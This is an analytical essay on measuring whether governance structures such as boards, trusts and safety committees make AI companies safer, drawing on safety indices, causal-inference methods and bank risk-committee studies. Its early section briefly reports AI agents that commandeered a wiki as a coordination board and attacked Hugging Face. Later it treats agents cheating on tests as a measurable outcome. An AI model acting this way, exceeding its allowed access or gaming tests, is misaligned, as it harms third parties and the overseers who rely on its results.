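Incident databases come closest to recording harm itself. The best known is the AI Incident Database, whose editors review cases that the public submits, mostly on the basis of news stories. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that searches the news automatically. Both add cases continuously, but they can only add cases that somebody has made public:

reported incidents = actual incidents × share that becomes public

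Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 20 serious incidents a year and the public learns of 30% of them, so an incident database records 6. The company then sets up a board safety committee that cuts the number of incidents to 15 and requires more disclosure, so the public learns of 60% and the database records 9. Reported incidents have risen by half although actual incidents have fallen by a quarter. A company could also improve its record without becoming safer by disclosing fewer of its incidents.

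This kind of delay happens. In September 2026 it emerged that OpenAI agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for working on tasks together. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, writes that OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months without disclosing it. A researcher who counted incidents over the summer would have missed this one. Another incident became public in July because the victim, the AI company Hugging Face, disclosed that agents had attacked it. OpenAI confirmed five days later that the agents were its own.

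Lists that specialists compile have a different bias. In METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 18 of the cases come from METR's tests of models that developers had shared with it. A developer that shares its models can therefore have more entries than one that doesn't, even if its models behave better.

Incident counts also need to be adjusted for use. A company with a billion users will have more incidents than one with a million, and companies seldom publish comparable usage figures. When anyone can download a model and run it privately, it may be impossible to tell how much harm it has done or which company's model was involved.

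### Indices that award points for governance

Combining measures is appealing because each has weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute's index is the most prominent attempt. The fourth edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven outside experts received the evidence and gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains.

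Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+ on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI got 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32 and xAI 0.65. Mistral was last with 0.33.

The index brings together a wide range of evidence, and its indicators stay largely the same between editions. But it mixes things that a causal study has to keep apart. One indicator records whether a company answered the Future of Life Institute's own survey, and another whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could improve on both without changing a model. The institute also lists ways for each company to raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some would presumably reduce risk, such as OpenAI assessing the dangers of using a model internally before staff start using it widely. Publishing a governance structure, which the institute recommends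 to several other companies, might not change anything else about a company.

The most serious problem here is that the index awards points for governance, so its overall score cannot test whether governance makes companies safer. In the governance domain, the experts consider, among other things, whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. Suppose two companies have the same models, tests and safety record, but one gets a C for governance and the other an F. A C is worth 2 points and an F nothing, so the first company's overall score is 2/6, or 0.33 points, higher. That is more than the 0.27 points between OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A researcher who used the overall score as the outcome would conclude that good governance goes with safety, but the relation would come only from how the score is calculated.

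SaferAI's ranking of AI companies changes when governance, which makes up a quarter of the total score, is left out. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 34% to 33% on the full score. If we average only the other three parts, OpenAI leads by 33% to 29%, and G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI helped to write, falls from third place to fifth.

A researcher should therefore at least leave out the governance domain, but that may not be enough. The institute's safety frameworks domain also has an indicator for risk governance. An expert who admires a company's trust or foundation may also grade the company's testing more generously, which could be one reason companies that do well in one domain tend to do well in others.

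Agreement between indices would be some reassurance, but they often disagree. Stelling and colleagues put Meta (21%) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), while another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on written commitments, which is reasonable but means that the two rankings measure different things.

A stronger test is whether a rating predicts later outcomes. Investors have long bought ratings of how well companies are governed, and *Rating the Ratings* (Daines, Gow and Larcker, 2010) compared several of these with later outcomes at US companies, including corrections to published accounts, shareholder lawsuits, profits and share returns. The ratings predicted these outcomes far less well than their sellers claimed. Ratings from different firms were also only weakly correlated, and one firm's ratings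 were unrelated to its own advice on how shareholders should vote.

Those firms had thousands of companies to learn from and a commercial reason to be accurate, so we should not assume that AI safety indices do better. Nobody seems to have tested the indices in the same way. Comparing the grades from summer 2026 with incidents and test results in 2027 would be simple. But with nine companies, the correlation would have to be at least 0.67 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so a moderately good index would probably fail.

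### Why a clean record proves little

Researchers could also ignore ratings and wait for the outcome that matters most, a catastrophe such as a biological attack that a model made possible. If five companies operated for three years without one, those 15 company-years would seem to reflect well on whatever governance the companies have.

If catastrophes happen independently at a constant rate of r per company per year, the probability of seeing none in 15 company-years is e^(−15r). To find the highest rate that this record leaves within the usual 95% bound, we look for the r at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

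e^(−15r) = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/15 = 0.20

The five companies' record of three years without a catastrophe is compatible with a rate of up to about 20% a year per company. At that rate, the five together would average one catastrophe a year, but they would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of going three years without one. There may be good reasons to think the true rate is much lower, but they have to come from other evidence.

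It takes 300 company-years without a catastrophe, or 60 years for five companies, to bring the 95% upper bound on the annual catastrophe rate down to 1%. Comparing governance structures takes even more data. If a better structure halved the rate from 2% to 1% a year, a study would need about 2,300 company-years with the structure and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. These figures also assume a constant rate, which is optimistic because models become more capable every few months. A safe year with an older model is therefore weak evidence about the next one.

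Studies of governance therefore have to rely on events that are more frequent than catastrophes and plausibly lead to them, much as aviation investigators learn from near misses. They also need evidence that reducing these events reduces the risk of catastrophe, because a company might stop its agents from cheating without strengthening its safeguards against biological misuse.

### Outcomes to fix in advance

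With 37 indicators and 17 benchmarks to choose from, a researcher can nearly always find something that improved after a change in governance. Suppose the change had no effect at all and the researcher tested 17 unrelated outcomes at the 5% level. The chance of at least one "significant" result would be 58%. A good study would therefore publish a short list of outcomes before collecting the data and leave out any score that counts governance or promises. A reasonable list might be:

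| Outcome | Who would measure it | What to settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Share of models released before the company finished testing them for dangerous abilities | Evaluators with access to company records | Which tests count, and whether "release" includes use by the company's own staff |
| Share of serious problems found by outside evaluators that the company fixed before release | The same evaluators, under identical terms at every company | What makes a problem serious, and who decides that it is fixed |
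| Cheating rate on private tests | At least two testers without ties to the companies | Which models, which instructions, and how soon after release |
| Success rate of attacks on safeguards against biological and chemical misuse | The same testers | How many attempts attackers get, and how skilled they are |
| Serious incidents that outsiders discovered, relative to use | Incident databases, victims and regulators | The threshold for "serious", the measure of use, and a long enough wait for late disclosures |

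The first outcome is probably the best main outcome. Any effect of a board should appear there early, and release decisions depend less on the training details that differ between Gemini models. A company could still game this outcome by shortening its list of required tests and finishing them all on time, so the evaluators should set one list and apply it to every company.

The people who judge the records should not know which company the records come from or whether its governance had changed. Removing names and dates may make this feasible for release decisions, but well-known incidents would still reveal the company. The study should also track the same outcomes at rival companies, since a cautious board may shift some of the risk to them.

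## Comparisons across companies

The simplest test of whether governance makes AI companies safer is to check whether the better-governed companies do less harm. The Future of Life Institute's index from July 2026 makes this easy, because its expert panel graded nine companies on "Governance and Accountability" and also on "Current Harms", where a higher grade means less harm:

| Company | Governance and Accountability | Current Harms |
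|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C |
| Meta | D+ | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | F | C- |
| DeepSeek | F | D- |
| xAI | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

To compare the two columns, we can rank the companies in each, giving tied companies the average of the places they share. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.83, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. If the grades were unrelated, a correlation this strong would occur only about one time in a hundred.

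But the governance grade has little to do with trusts or boards, because three of its four indicators concern whistleblowing and only the fourth covers a company's legal structure. The institute also scored the quality of each whistleblowing policy out of 10. Anthropic (which has a trust) got 5.7, Google (a conventional corporation) got 5.6 and OpenAI (which is under a foundation) got 5.4, so the scores differed little despite the different legal structures. The correlation also comes mostly from the gap between these three companies and the other six. Among those six it is only 0.35, which could easily be due to chance in such a small group.

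### Why the two grades go together

The two grades would probably be correlated even if governance didn't reduce harm, though it may well do so. An expert's good impression of a company in one domain may carry over to another. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many experts graded both domains.

Disclosure also affects both grades. The institute gave a 0 to any feature of a whistleblowing policy it found no information about. Z.ai skipped those questions in the survey and got 0 overall, although it may have a policy that outsiders haven't seen. Openness probably helps the harms grade too, since reviewers consider how a company responded to incidents and which safeguards it has described.

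The index's "Information Sharing" domain offers a rough check on this. It covers such things as whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models and whether it answered the institute's survey. Answering a survey presumably doesn't prevent harm, but the grades for information sharing correlate with the harms grades at 0.82, almost exactly as strongly as the governance grades do. Both correlations probably reflect something else about the companies.

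Several things could influence both a company's governance and its safety. Founders who worry about safety tend to choose unusual governance and also spend more on safeguards. Large companies can afford both a compliance department and a safety team. Country matters too, because China has no legal framework for protecting whistleblowers, and three of the nine companies are Chinese. Another possible influence is the choice to release models that anyone can download and modify, as four of the five companies with the lowest governance grades do. Mistral, one of the four, told Axios that the index penalises such models (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). One of the harms indicators does cover whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is hard once the model is on their own computers.

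### How large the error could be

Atanasov and Black (2015), in *Shock-Based Causal Inference in Corporate Finance and Accounting Research*, give the standard formula for the error that comes from leaving out a cause of this kind. Suppose the harms grade depends on governance and on how cautious the founders are, which nobody has measured. A "short" regression relates harms to governance alone. The "long" regression, which we would prefer, also includes the founders' caution. The two are related as follows:

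b = b_long + d × f

Here b is the slope on governance in the short regression, and b_long is the slope once caution is held fixed. The coefficient d is the effect of caution on the harms grade with governance held fixed, and f is how much more cautious the founders are, on average, at companies whose governance is one point better. Statisticians call the product d × f omitted-variable bias.

For the nine companies, b is 0.67. That is, if we convert the letters into grade points, one more point for governance goes with 0.67 more points for harms. The other numbers in this table are invented, and each row fits the real slope equally well:

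| Omitted cause | d | f | Bias (d × f) | Effect of governance (b_long) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' caution, if it matters a lot | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Founders' caution, if it matters less | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Capability of the company's models | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.20 | 0.87 |

Governance has almost no effect in the first row, while in the last row it has a larger effect than the raw comparison suggests, because the companies with the best governance also have the most capable models, which can do more harm. Nobody knows d or f for the AI industry. There are also probably several omitted causes, each with its own d × f, so we can't tell whether the total bias is positive or negative.

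The usual remedy is to measure the omitted causes and add them to the regression, but nine companies are too few to add many. A regression that included governance and seven other variables would fit all nine harms grades perfectly, even if the variables were random numbers.

### Obstacles beyond omitted causes

Atanasov and Black list ten obstacles to inferring causation from a governance correlation, and measuring the omitted causes would deal with only some of them. Reverse causation would remain. Regressing governance on harm usually gives a slope with the same sign as regressing harm on governance, so we can't tell from the slope which came first. A company with a clean record may find it easy to accept outside scrutiny, while another may set up a safety committee because it has just had a scandal.

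Governance and safety can also affect each other at the same time, which economists call simultaneity. Suppose that each point of board strictness prevents one incident a year, and that boards set their strictness at 2 plus half the number of incidents they see each year. A company that would have 11 incidents a year with zero strictness settles at a strictness of 5 and has 6 incidents. A company that would have 14 settles at a strictness of 6 and has 8. The company with the stricter board has two more incidents, so a researcher who compared the two would conclude that strictness does harm, although it prevents incidents at both.

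Signalling is a subtler problem. Atanasov and Black compare it to students who stay in education to show employers how clever they are, even if the extra years teach them nothing useful. A company might likewise create a trust to show customers, regulators and job applicants that its managers take safety seriously. The signal could be accurate, and companies with trusts could be safer, even if the trustees made no difference. In that case, a law requiring every company to have a trust would not make companies safer, and having a trust would no longer signal anything.

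The effect of a structure may also differ between companies. A safety committee might prevent four hasty releases at a company where the directors can overrule the chief executive, and none at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls the board. The average effect, two releases prevented, would be wrong for both companies. A researcher could estimate the effect separately for each type of company, but a sample of nine companies would often include only one or two of a given type.

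Measurement error is sometimes less worrying, because purely random error in a governance score pulls the slope towards zero:

observed slope = true slope × share of the variation in scores that is real

Random error in governance scores makes the observed slope smaller than the true one. If the true slope is 0.6 and a third of the variation in governance scores is random error, the observed slope will be 0.4. Random error in the harms grade would make the slope less precise but wouldn't bias it. The errors in the index aren't random, however. If a secretive company gets too low a grade for both governance and harms, the shared error creates a positive correlation even if the two are unrelated. Researchers therefore can't argue here, as they often do, that the true relation must be stronger than the positive one they observe.

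### How such correlations fared in corporate finance

Economists have made comparisons like this for decades, with far more companies and much better data. Atanasov and Black searched the 2001 to 2011 issues of 22 journals and found 863 empirical studies relating corporate governance to company value or another outcome. Only a small minority had a convincing way to establish cause, and most of those relied on an outside shock, such as a change in the law.

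Researchers have studied the independence of directors extensively. In *The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, Bhagat and Black (1998) measured it at large American companies as the share of independent directors minus the share of insiders. They found that companies with more independent boards did not perform better over the long term. Companies with low profits tended to make their boards more independent, as bargaining models of boards predict, but they found no evidence that this helped.

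Wintoki, Linck and Netter, in *Endogeneity and the Dynamics of Internal Corporate Governance*, used data on 6,000 companies from 1991 to 2003 to show how much the answer depends on the method:

| Method | Relation between board independence and performance |
|---|---|
| Plain comparison across companies | Negative |
| Comparison of each company with its own average (company fixed effects) | Positive |
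| Plain comparison that takes past performance into account | Over 90% smaller, and indistinguishable from zero |
| Dynamic panel estimator | No significant relation |

Company fixed effects are the usual next step after a plain comparison. The researcher gives each company its own constant in the regression, which amounts to measuring the company's governance and performance relative to its own averages. This removes the influence of everything about a company that stays the same during the study, such as its home country or its founders' temperament. Things that change, such as the company's wealth, the capability of its models or the departure of its safety staff, can still influence the results.

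Fixed effects also make little use of companies whose governance never changes, and most AI companies are in this group. The structures of Google DeepMind and Meta stayed the same between the index's winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, so their grades could be used only to measure the general trend. xAI changed owners when SpaceX bought it in February 2026, and its overall grade fell from D to F. But xAI also failed to return the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time since the first edition. DeepSeek's grade fell from D to F too, although the institute reported no change in its structure.

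Fixed effects are reliable only if a company's past results don't influence its present governance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company usually has 4 incidents a year. In one unlucky year it has 8, so it sets up a safety committee, and the next year it is back to 4. Fixed effects compare the company with its own past, so the committee appears to have halved incidents even if it did nothing. Comparisons across companies tend to make committees look worse than they are, because bad records lead companies to set them up. This difference helps explain why the sign flipped in the table. Wintoki and colleagues suggest that opposite biases of this kind may partly explain why earlier studies of independent directors disagreed.

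### What the dynamic panel estimator does

The method that Wintoki and colleagues prefer tries to turn this problem into a source of information. If past performance shapes governance, then a company's history can help to predict its governance today. In simplified form, the model is:

performance this year = α × performance last year + β × governance this year + company constant + surprise

The aim is to find β, the effect of governance. The estimator works in four steps:

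1. It includes last year's performance as a cause of this year's, so that governance gets neither credit nor blame for a good or bad run that was already under way.
2. It subtracts each year's equation from the next year's. The company constant is the same in both years and drops out.
3. The change in governance may still be a response to last year's surprise. The estimator therefore uses only the part of the change that older data can predict, such as performance and governance from two or more years earlier. The older data serve as instruments, variables that shift governance and affect the outcome in no other way.
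4. It chooses α and β so that the older data are as unrelated as possible to the surprises that remain.

This works only if the old data are unrelated to new surprises. If bad luck in one year tends to carry over into the next, the two will be related and the instruments will fail. The model also has to include everything that changes over time and affects both governance and performance, which Wintoki and colleagues admit is unlikely. Older data are less likely to be related to recent events, but they also predict governance less well. Subtracting one year's data from another's can magnify measurement errors. Statistical tests can detect some of these failures, but in the researchers' simulations the tests could miss a bias of up to about 25%.

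These assumptions would fit AI companies poorly. A flaw in how a company trains its models may persist through several generations, so one bad year makes another more likely. The more basic problem is that there are so few companies. The Future of Life Institute's index has had four editions, and the third step uses up the first two editions. That leaves at most 18 observations, from nine companies, while the older grades already supply six instruments. With so many instruments for so few companies, old grades will seem to predict changes in governance by coincidence, and the estimate will move back towards the biased one that the method is meant to replace.

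Boards may still affect safety, because Wintoki and colleagues studied profitability rather than harm and could have missed a small effect, or effects that differ between companies. But the relation they found among 6,000 companies was negative, positive or absent depending on the method, so a correlation among nine deserves little weight. Atanasov and Black are fairly lenient about studies without a shock, and think that one with fixed effects and many control variables can provide a clue to causation, sometimes a strong one. The correlation of 0.83 uses neither, so it is a weak clue.

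### Four companies that weakened their pledges to pause

A different comparison may be more informative, because it concerns something that companies with very different governance all did. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or dropped an earlier pledge to hold back a model that became too dangerous. The Future of Life Institute traced the changes in their published policies:

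| Company | Who appoints the directors | Earlier pledge | Later wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mostly a trust | Pause whenever safety measures can't keep up with the models | Delay as needed, but only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead (February 2026) |
| OpenAI | A non-profit foundation | Release a model only if its risk after safeguards is "medium" or lower | Requirements may change if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (April 2025) |
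| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's founders, who control most of the parent company's votes | Put development or release on hold if safeguards aren't ready | First a hold that "may" happen, then no commitment |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, through his majority of the votes | Stop development at the highest level of risk | "Develop with mitigations" (April 2026) |

A shared pressure, most obviously competition, is a likelier explanation than governance structure for why none of the four companies held firm. If structure largely determined how companies treat such pledges, we would expect at least one to have done so. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive said that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested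 that no company could slow down alone without regulation. Anthropic's new wording also resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows.

This is some evidence that governance makes no difference, but it is far from proof. All four companies weakened their pledges, but not necessarily by the same amount. If competition alone would have cut the strength of every company's pledge from 10 to 3, and Anthropic's trust kept its pledge at 5, every pledge would still have weakened even though the trust had a real effect. Anthropic did keep a conditional pledge, while Google DeepMind kept none. Anthropic's new policy also requires both the board and the trust to explicitly approve any decision to go ahead that relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks. But Anthropic started with one of the firmest pledges, so it is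 hard to say which company gave up more.

The timing complicates the comparison too. Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026, two months before it announced that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority. OpenAI changed its policy six months before it signed its memorandum with California's attorney general on the safety committee's powers. So neither change was a test of the structure the company has today. There is some later evidence on Anthropic, whose *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, after the majority was announced, and still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

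The four companies are also not independent observations. OpenAI's policy explicitly refers to what rivals do, and Anthropic's reasons for changing its policy were largely about rivals. If each company loosened its pledge partly because another had done so, a firmer board at the first company to move might have kept all four pledges in place for longer. Governance would then have mattered a great deal, but a comparison of the four companies would show no difference between them.

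Finally, a company can weaken a pledge without becoming less safe. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the original commitment as a promise to pause if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. A company might quietly break such a promise when the time came, so a more modest promise that it keeps could do more good. One of Anthropic's directors publicly defended the change and, according to Semafor, preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The board may have considered the pledge carefully and decided that dropping it was safer. The policies alone don't show whether this was good judgement or a rationalisation of commercial pressure.

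The pattern does count against a bolder claim that defenders of these structures sometimes seem to make, that the right governance will make a company keep a promise that puts it at a disadvantage, whatever its rivals do. None of the four quite different structures did this when it had the chance.

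## Boards and risk committees required by law

Comparisons across companies mislead mainly because companies choose their own governance. A law can remove that choice by requiring some companies to set up a board safety committee. If the requirement doesn't depend on how cautious each company is, the founders' caution no longer determines which companies have a committee. Researchers can then use the companies the law doesn't cover to estimate what would have happened without it.

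Economists can rarely run experiments on boards, so they value such laws. Of the 863 governance studies that Atanasov and Black collected, only 75 relied on a shock (a change imposed on companies from outside), usually a legal one. None was a randomised trial, in which researchers choose at random which companies get a new structure.

### What makes a good shock

Atanasov and Black set five conditions for a shock that can support a claim about cause and effect:

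1. The shock is strong enough to change governance or managers' incentives noticeably.
2. It comes from outside. Companies didn't choose it, couldn't adapt to it in advance and expect it to last.
3. It sorts companies into treated and control groups almost as if by lot, apart from the characteristic that the law itself uses, such as size.
4. The two groups were otherwise similar beforehand, as far as researchers can measure.
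5. It affects the outcome only through the change in governance. This is the only-through condition.

The only-through condition is often the hardest to meet, because legislators seldom change one thing at a time. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, made boards more independent. It also made chief executives certify their companies' accounts and required expensive new internal controls. If fraud then fell, either the independent directors or the controls might be the cause. A law that required AI companies to start safety committees and outside testing on the same day would create the same problem.

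No statistical test can prove that a shock meets all five conditions, but placebo tests can expose some failures. Researchers can pretend the law took effect in a different year, or look at an outcome the law shouldn't affect. If they find an "effect" in either case, something other than the law is probably affecting the results.

### Two ways to use a law

Difference-in-differences compares how much the two groups change over the same period:

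effect = (treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law forces some AI companies to set up a safety committee. Hasty releases per company then fall from 8 a year to 5 at the companies the law covers, and from 6 to 4 at the others. The estimated effect is (5 − 8) − (4 − 6) = −1, or one fewer hasty release per company per year. This calculation adjusts for the covered companies having been more reckless to begin with, and for improvements that reach every company equally, such as better testing software.

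Researchers usually write this as a regression, where "treated" and "after" are each 1 or 0:

outcome = β₀ + β₁ × treated + β₂ × after + β₃ × (treated × after) + other causes

Here β₃ is the effect. In the example, β₀ is 6, β₁ is 2, β₂ is −2 and β₃ is −1.

The method assumes parallel trends, which here means that hasty releases at the treated companies would also have fallen by two without the law. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the law, but they can check whether the two groups followed similar trends before it. Similar earlier trends support the assumption but don't prove it. If legislators acted because the treated companies had just had an unusually bad year, those companies would probably have improved more than the others anyway.

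Regression discontinuity needs a cut-off instead. If a law applies only to companies above a certain size, those just above the line must comply and those just below it need not, although they hardly differ. The simplest version is:

outcome = α + δ × (above the cut-off) + γ × size + other causes

The term with γ allows risk to rise or fall smoothly with size, and δ is the sudden jump at the cut-off. To read δ as the effect of the law, researchers have to assume that nothing else changes at the cut-off and that companies don't choose which side of it they fall on, for example by staying small. They also have to check that they haven't mistaken a curve for a jump. Even then, the result applies only to companies near the cut-off.

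Some companies below the cut-off may set up a committee anyway, and some above it may not comply. Researchers can then divide one jump by the other:

effect of a committee = jump in the outcome / jump in the share of companies with a committee

If the share of companies with a risk committee rises from 50% to 90% at the cut-off and the incident rate falls by 2 percentage points, the estimated effect of having a committee is a fall of 2/0.4, or 5 percentage points. This estimate applies only to companies that set up a committee because of the law, not to those that would have had one anyway.

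The details of a law can determine whether anyone will be able to evaluate it. If every AI startup had to have a safety committee, as Fan and Nguyen propose, there would be no startups without one to use as controls. A size threshold would exempt some startups, which could then serve as controls, but this would help only if enough companies were close to the threshold.

### Risk committees at American banks

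The closest precedent for a compulsory AI safety committee comes from banking. After the financial crisis of 2008, many American politicians blamed bank boards for not understanding the risks their managers took. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 required listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee. The committee had to be separate from other committees, have an independent chair, meet at least quarterly and include a risk expert. Rules under the Act also required banks with at least $50 billion in assets to appoint a chief risk officer, an executive who reports to both the chief executive and the committee.

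Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, used both methods to study the change. Their data cover 94 banks from 2005 to 2015, or 980 bank-years (one bank observed for one year). Many banks already had what the law demanded, so the researchers counted a bank as treated only if the law forced it to change:

| Requirement | Treated banks | Control banks for difference-in-differences | Range for regression discontinuity |
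|---|---|---|---|
| Risk committee | 14 without one in 2010 | 38 that already had one | $3 billion to $17 billion in assets |
| Chief risk officer | 4 without one in 2010 | 19 that already had one | Too few banks near $50 billion |

The control banks are a good choice because the Dodd-Frank Act's trading restrictions and stress tests applied to banks with and without a committee. The effects of these rules cancel out as long as they were the same for both groups. Banks had almost five years to comply, so the study also leaves out the years between the Act and each treated bank's compliance.

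The regression discontinuity used banks below $10 billion that had no committee as controls. The researchers found only three usable banks near the $50 billion threshold, so they couldn't estimate a jump for chief risk officers.

The study's main measure of risk was how much a bank's share price moved from day to day. The study also used tail risk (the average loss on the worst 5% of trading days in a year), Moody's estimate of the chance that the bank would default within a year, and the bank's derivatives trading relative to its assets.

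Share price volatility fell by roughly one standard deviation after the Act, but it fell at both groups of banks, and slightly more at those that already had a committee. The regression discontinuity also showed no significant jump at $10 billion. In the test of chief risk officers, volatility at the treated banks rose by 0.004 relative to the controls, or 23% of the typical level. However, that result rests on four banks, and it disappeared when the researchers left out the crisis years 2008 and 2009.

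The published version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2024), reached the same conclusion. It extended the data to 2018 and added bad loans as a fifth measure, according to *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions*, a summary that the researchers wrote for the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Across 120 versions of the analysis, risk was significantly lower in 3%, significantly higher in 14%, and not significantly different in 83%. If the requirements had no effect, about 2.5% would be significant in each direction by chance. The versions overlap heavily, so the 14% is weak evidence of harm, but the results give no sign that the committees reduced risk.

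### What the bank studies could have missed

During the financial crisis, risk rose more at the control banks than at the banks that later had to set up a committee. Risk at the control banks therefore had further to fall afterwards, which casts doubt on the parallel-trends assumption and could hide a benefit of the new committees. Leaving out 2008 and 2009 reduces this problem, and committees still had no significant effect on volatility.

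The regression discontinuity has a different weakness, which is that the $10 billion line also determined which banks had to run their own stress tests and accept a cap on debit-card fees. A jump in risk at the line could have come from any of these rules, and no jump could mean that two effects cancelled out. However, banks don't seem to have shrunk to avoid the rules, since only one of the 53 banks above $10 billion in 2010 was below it in 2014.

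The groups were also small. A simple comparison of 14 treated and 38 control banks would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it were at least about 0.9 standard deviations of the banks' before-and-after changes, ignoring any gain in precision from control variables. For chief risk officers, with 4 treated and 19 control banks, the effect would have to be about 1.5 standard deviations. So the studies are much better evidence against a large reduction in risk than against a modest one.

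The word "risk" appeared an average of 170 times in a bank's annual filing in 2005 and 322 times in 2015. The increase at banks that had to add a committee did not differ significantly from the increase at the controls on this measure either. Anyone who had used the filings to measure safety would have concluded that both groups had become much safer, and someone who counts AI companies' safety promises today might reach a similar conclusion about them.

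### Committees that banks chose

Many large banks set up a risk committee before they had to. Among banks with more than $10 billion in assets, the share with a committee rose from 20% in 2003 to over 45% in 2007, and has exceeded 90% since 2014. If committees help most where boards want them, a study of the banks that waited for the law would understate how much committees help in general.

In data from 2003 to 2018, large banks that introduced a risk committee in 2010 or later showed no significant change in risk, loan losses or profits. Banks that had introduced one earlier had smaller losses on their worst trading days, although their share prices were more volatile overall. Among these early adopters, raising the share of committee members with risk expertise from none to half was associated with a fall in bad loans of 0.25% of assets, about half the average level. These banks also earned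 higher returns for the risk they took.

But this comparison brings back selection bias, since the early adopters chose to set up committees and presumably differed in other ways. The date also doesn't reliably show why a bank set up its committee, because some banks that did so after 2010 would have done it without the law. And early committees did not visibly help in the crisis. The 24 of 61 large banks that had a risk committee in 2006 had no less risk and no fewer bad loans in 2007 and 2008 than the others, after adjustment for size, complexity and similar differences.

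Interviews in 2017 with the chairs of 14 banks' risk committees give a more favourable picture of what the committees do. The chairs dealt mainly with the chief risk officer, often without the chief executive present, and regularly gave advice as well as checking on managers. None wanted to hand the work back to the audit committee. They reported spending about half of their meeting time on regulators' demands, which left less time for risks that no regulator had asked about. They also reported little disagreement between their committees and managers over risk policy, rating its frequency at 1.7 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5.

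That low score could mean that managers already took the committee's views into account, or that the committee seldom challenged them. The chairs are also not neutral, and those who agreed to talk may run unusually active committees. Still, nothing obvious suggests that these committees existed only on paper, and a committee can work hard without changing measured risk.

### Can a strong risk function still reduce risk?

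*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli 2012) gives the best-known evidence that risk governance can make banks safer. It scored 72 large American banks each year from 1994 to 2009 on six indicators, four about the chief risk officer's position in the bank and two about how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. A one-standard-deviation rise in the combined index was associated with 5.4% lower tail risk when comparing different banks, and 13.2% lower tail risk when comparing each bank with its own past.

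A bank that becomes more cautious may strengthen its controls and reduce its risks at the same time, without either causing the other. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli used as an instrument how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management after the Russian financial crisis of 1998. This predicted a bank's own risk management score in later years, and banks with higher predicted scores still had lower tail risk.

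The instrument is ingenious, but banks of similar size tend to have similar businesses, so it might be related to risk for reasons that have nothing to do with controls. Ellul and Yerramilli adjust for size, which helps if they have modeled the relation between size and risk correctly. They also tried a dynamic panel estimator, the method that Wintoki and colleagues prefer. It gave the same result, but the test of its instruments returned a p-value of exactly 1, a common sign of too many instruments for the data.

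These findings could all be true, because Ellul and Yerramilli measured the strength of risk management, while the Dodd-Frank studies measured whether a bank had a committee that met the legal description. Under the index's broader definition, every bank had some board committee overseeing risk in every year, and every bank had a chief risk officer by 2008. A law could therefore add a committee without strengthening risk management.

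The banks that a law forces to set up a risk committee may be those that benefit least from one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a committee reduces risk by 10% at complex banks and has no effect at simple ones. The complex banks set one up voluntarily, and the law then forces the simple ones to follow. A study of the law would correctly find no effect at the simple banks, while a comparison that includes the complex banks would find a reduction, which may be accurate for the complex ones.

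A committee may also improve a bank's decisions without reducing its risk. A board that understands its risks better may accept more of them, which can be good for shareholders. This makes evidence from banks harder to apply to AI, because a bank's share price mostly reflects gains and losses to its owners, not effects on the outsiders whom an AI accident would harm.

To advise a government considering a mandate, I'd rely mainly on the Dodd-Frank results, since they concern what happens when a law imposes a committee. They are less informative about companies that chose to have one. If a law forced a safety committee on Meta and nothing changed, OpenAI's committee might still work, because the directors who appoint it may want it to.

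### Norway's quota for women on boards

Even a law that looks like an ideal natural experiment can give misleading evidence. In the early 2000s, Norway passed a law requiring that women and men each hold about 40% of the board seats at its public limited companies. The motive was equality rather than company performance, and the law changed only who sat on boards. Women's share of seats rose from about 5% in 2001 to roughly 40% by early 2008.

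In *The Changing of the Boards*, Ahern and Dittmar (2012) concluded that the quota had done serious damage, with share prices dropping when the news broke and companies losing value over the following years. Part of their evidence was an event study, which measures how far share prices move, beyond the market's movement, when news arrives. The 94 companies they studied lost an average of 2.57% over the five days around 22 February 2002, when a minister unexpectedly backed a quota. Companies with no women on their boards did 3.52 percentage points worse than the rest.

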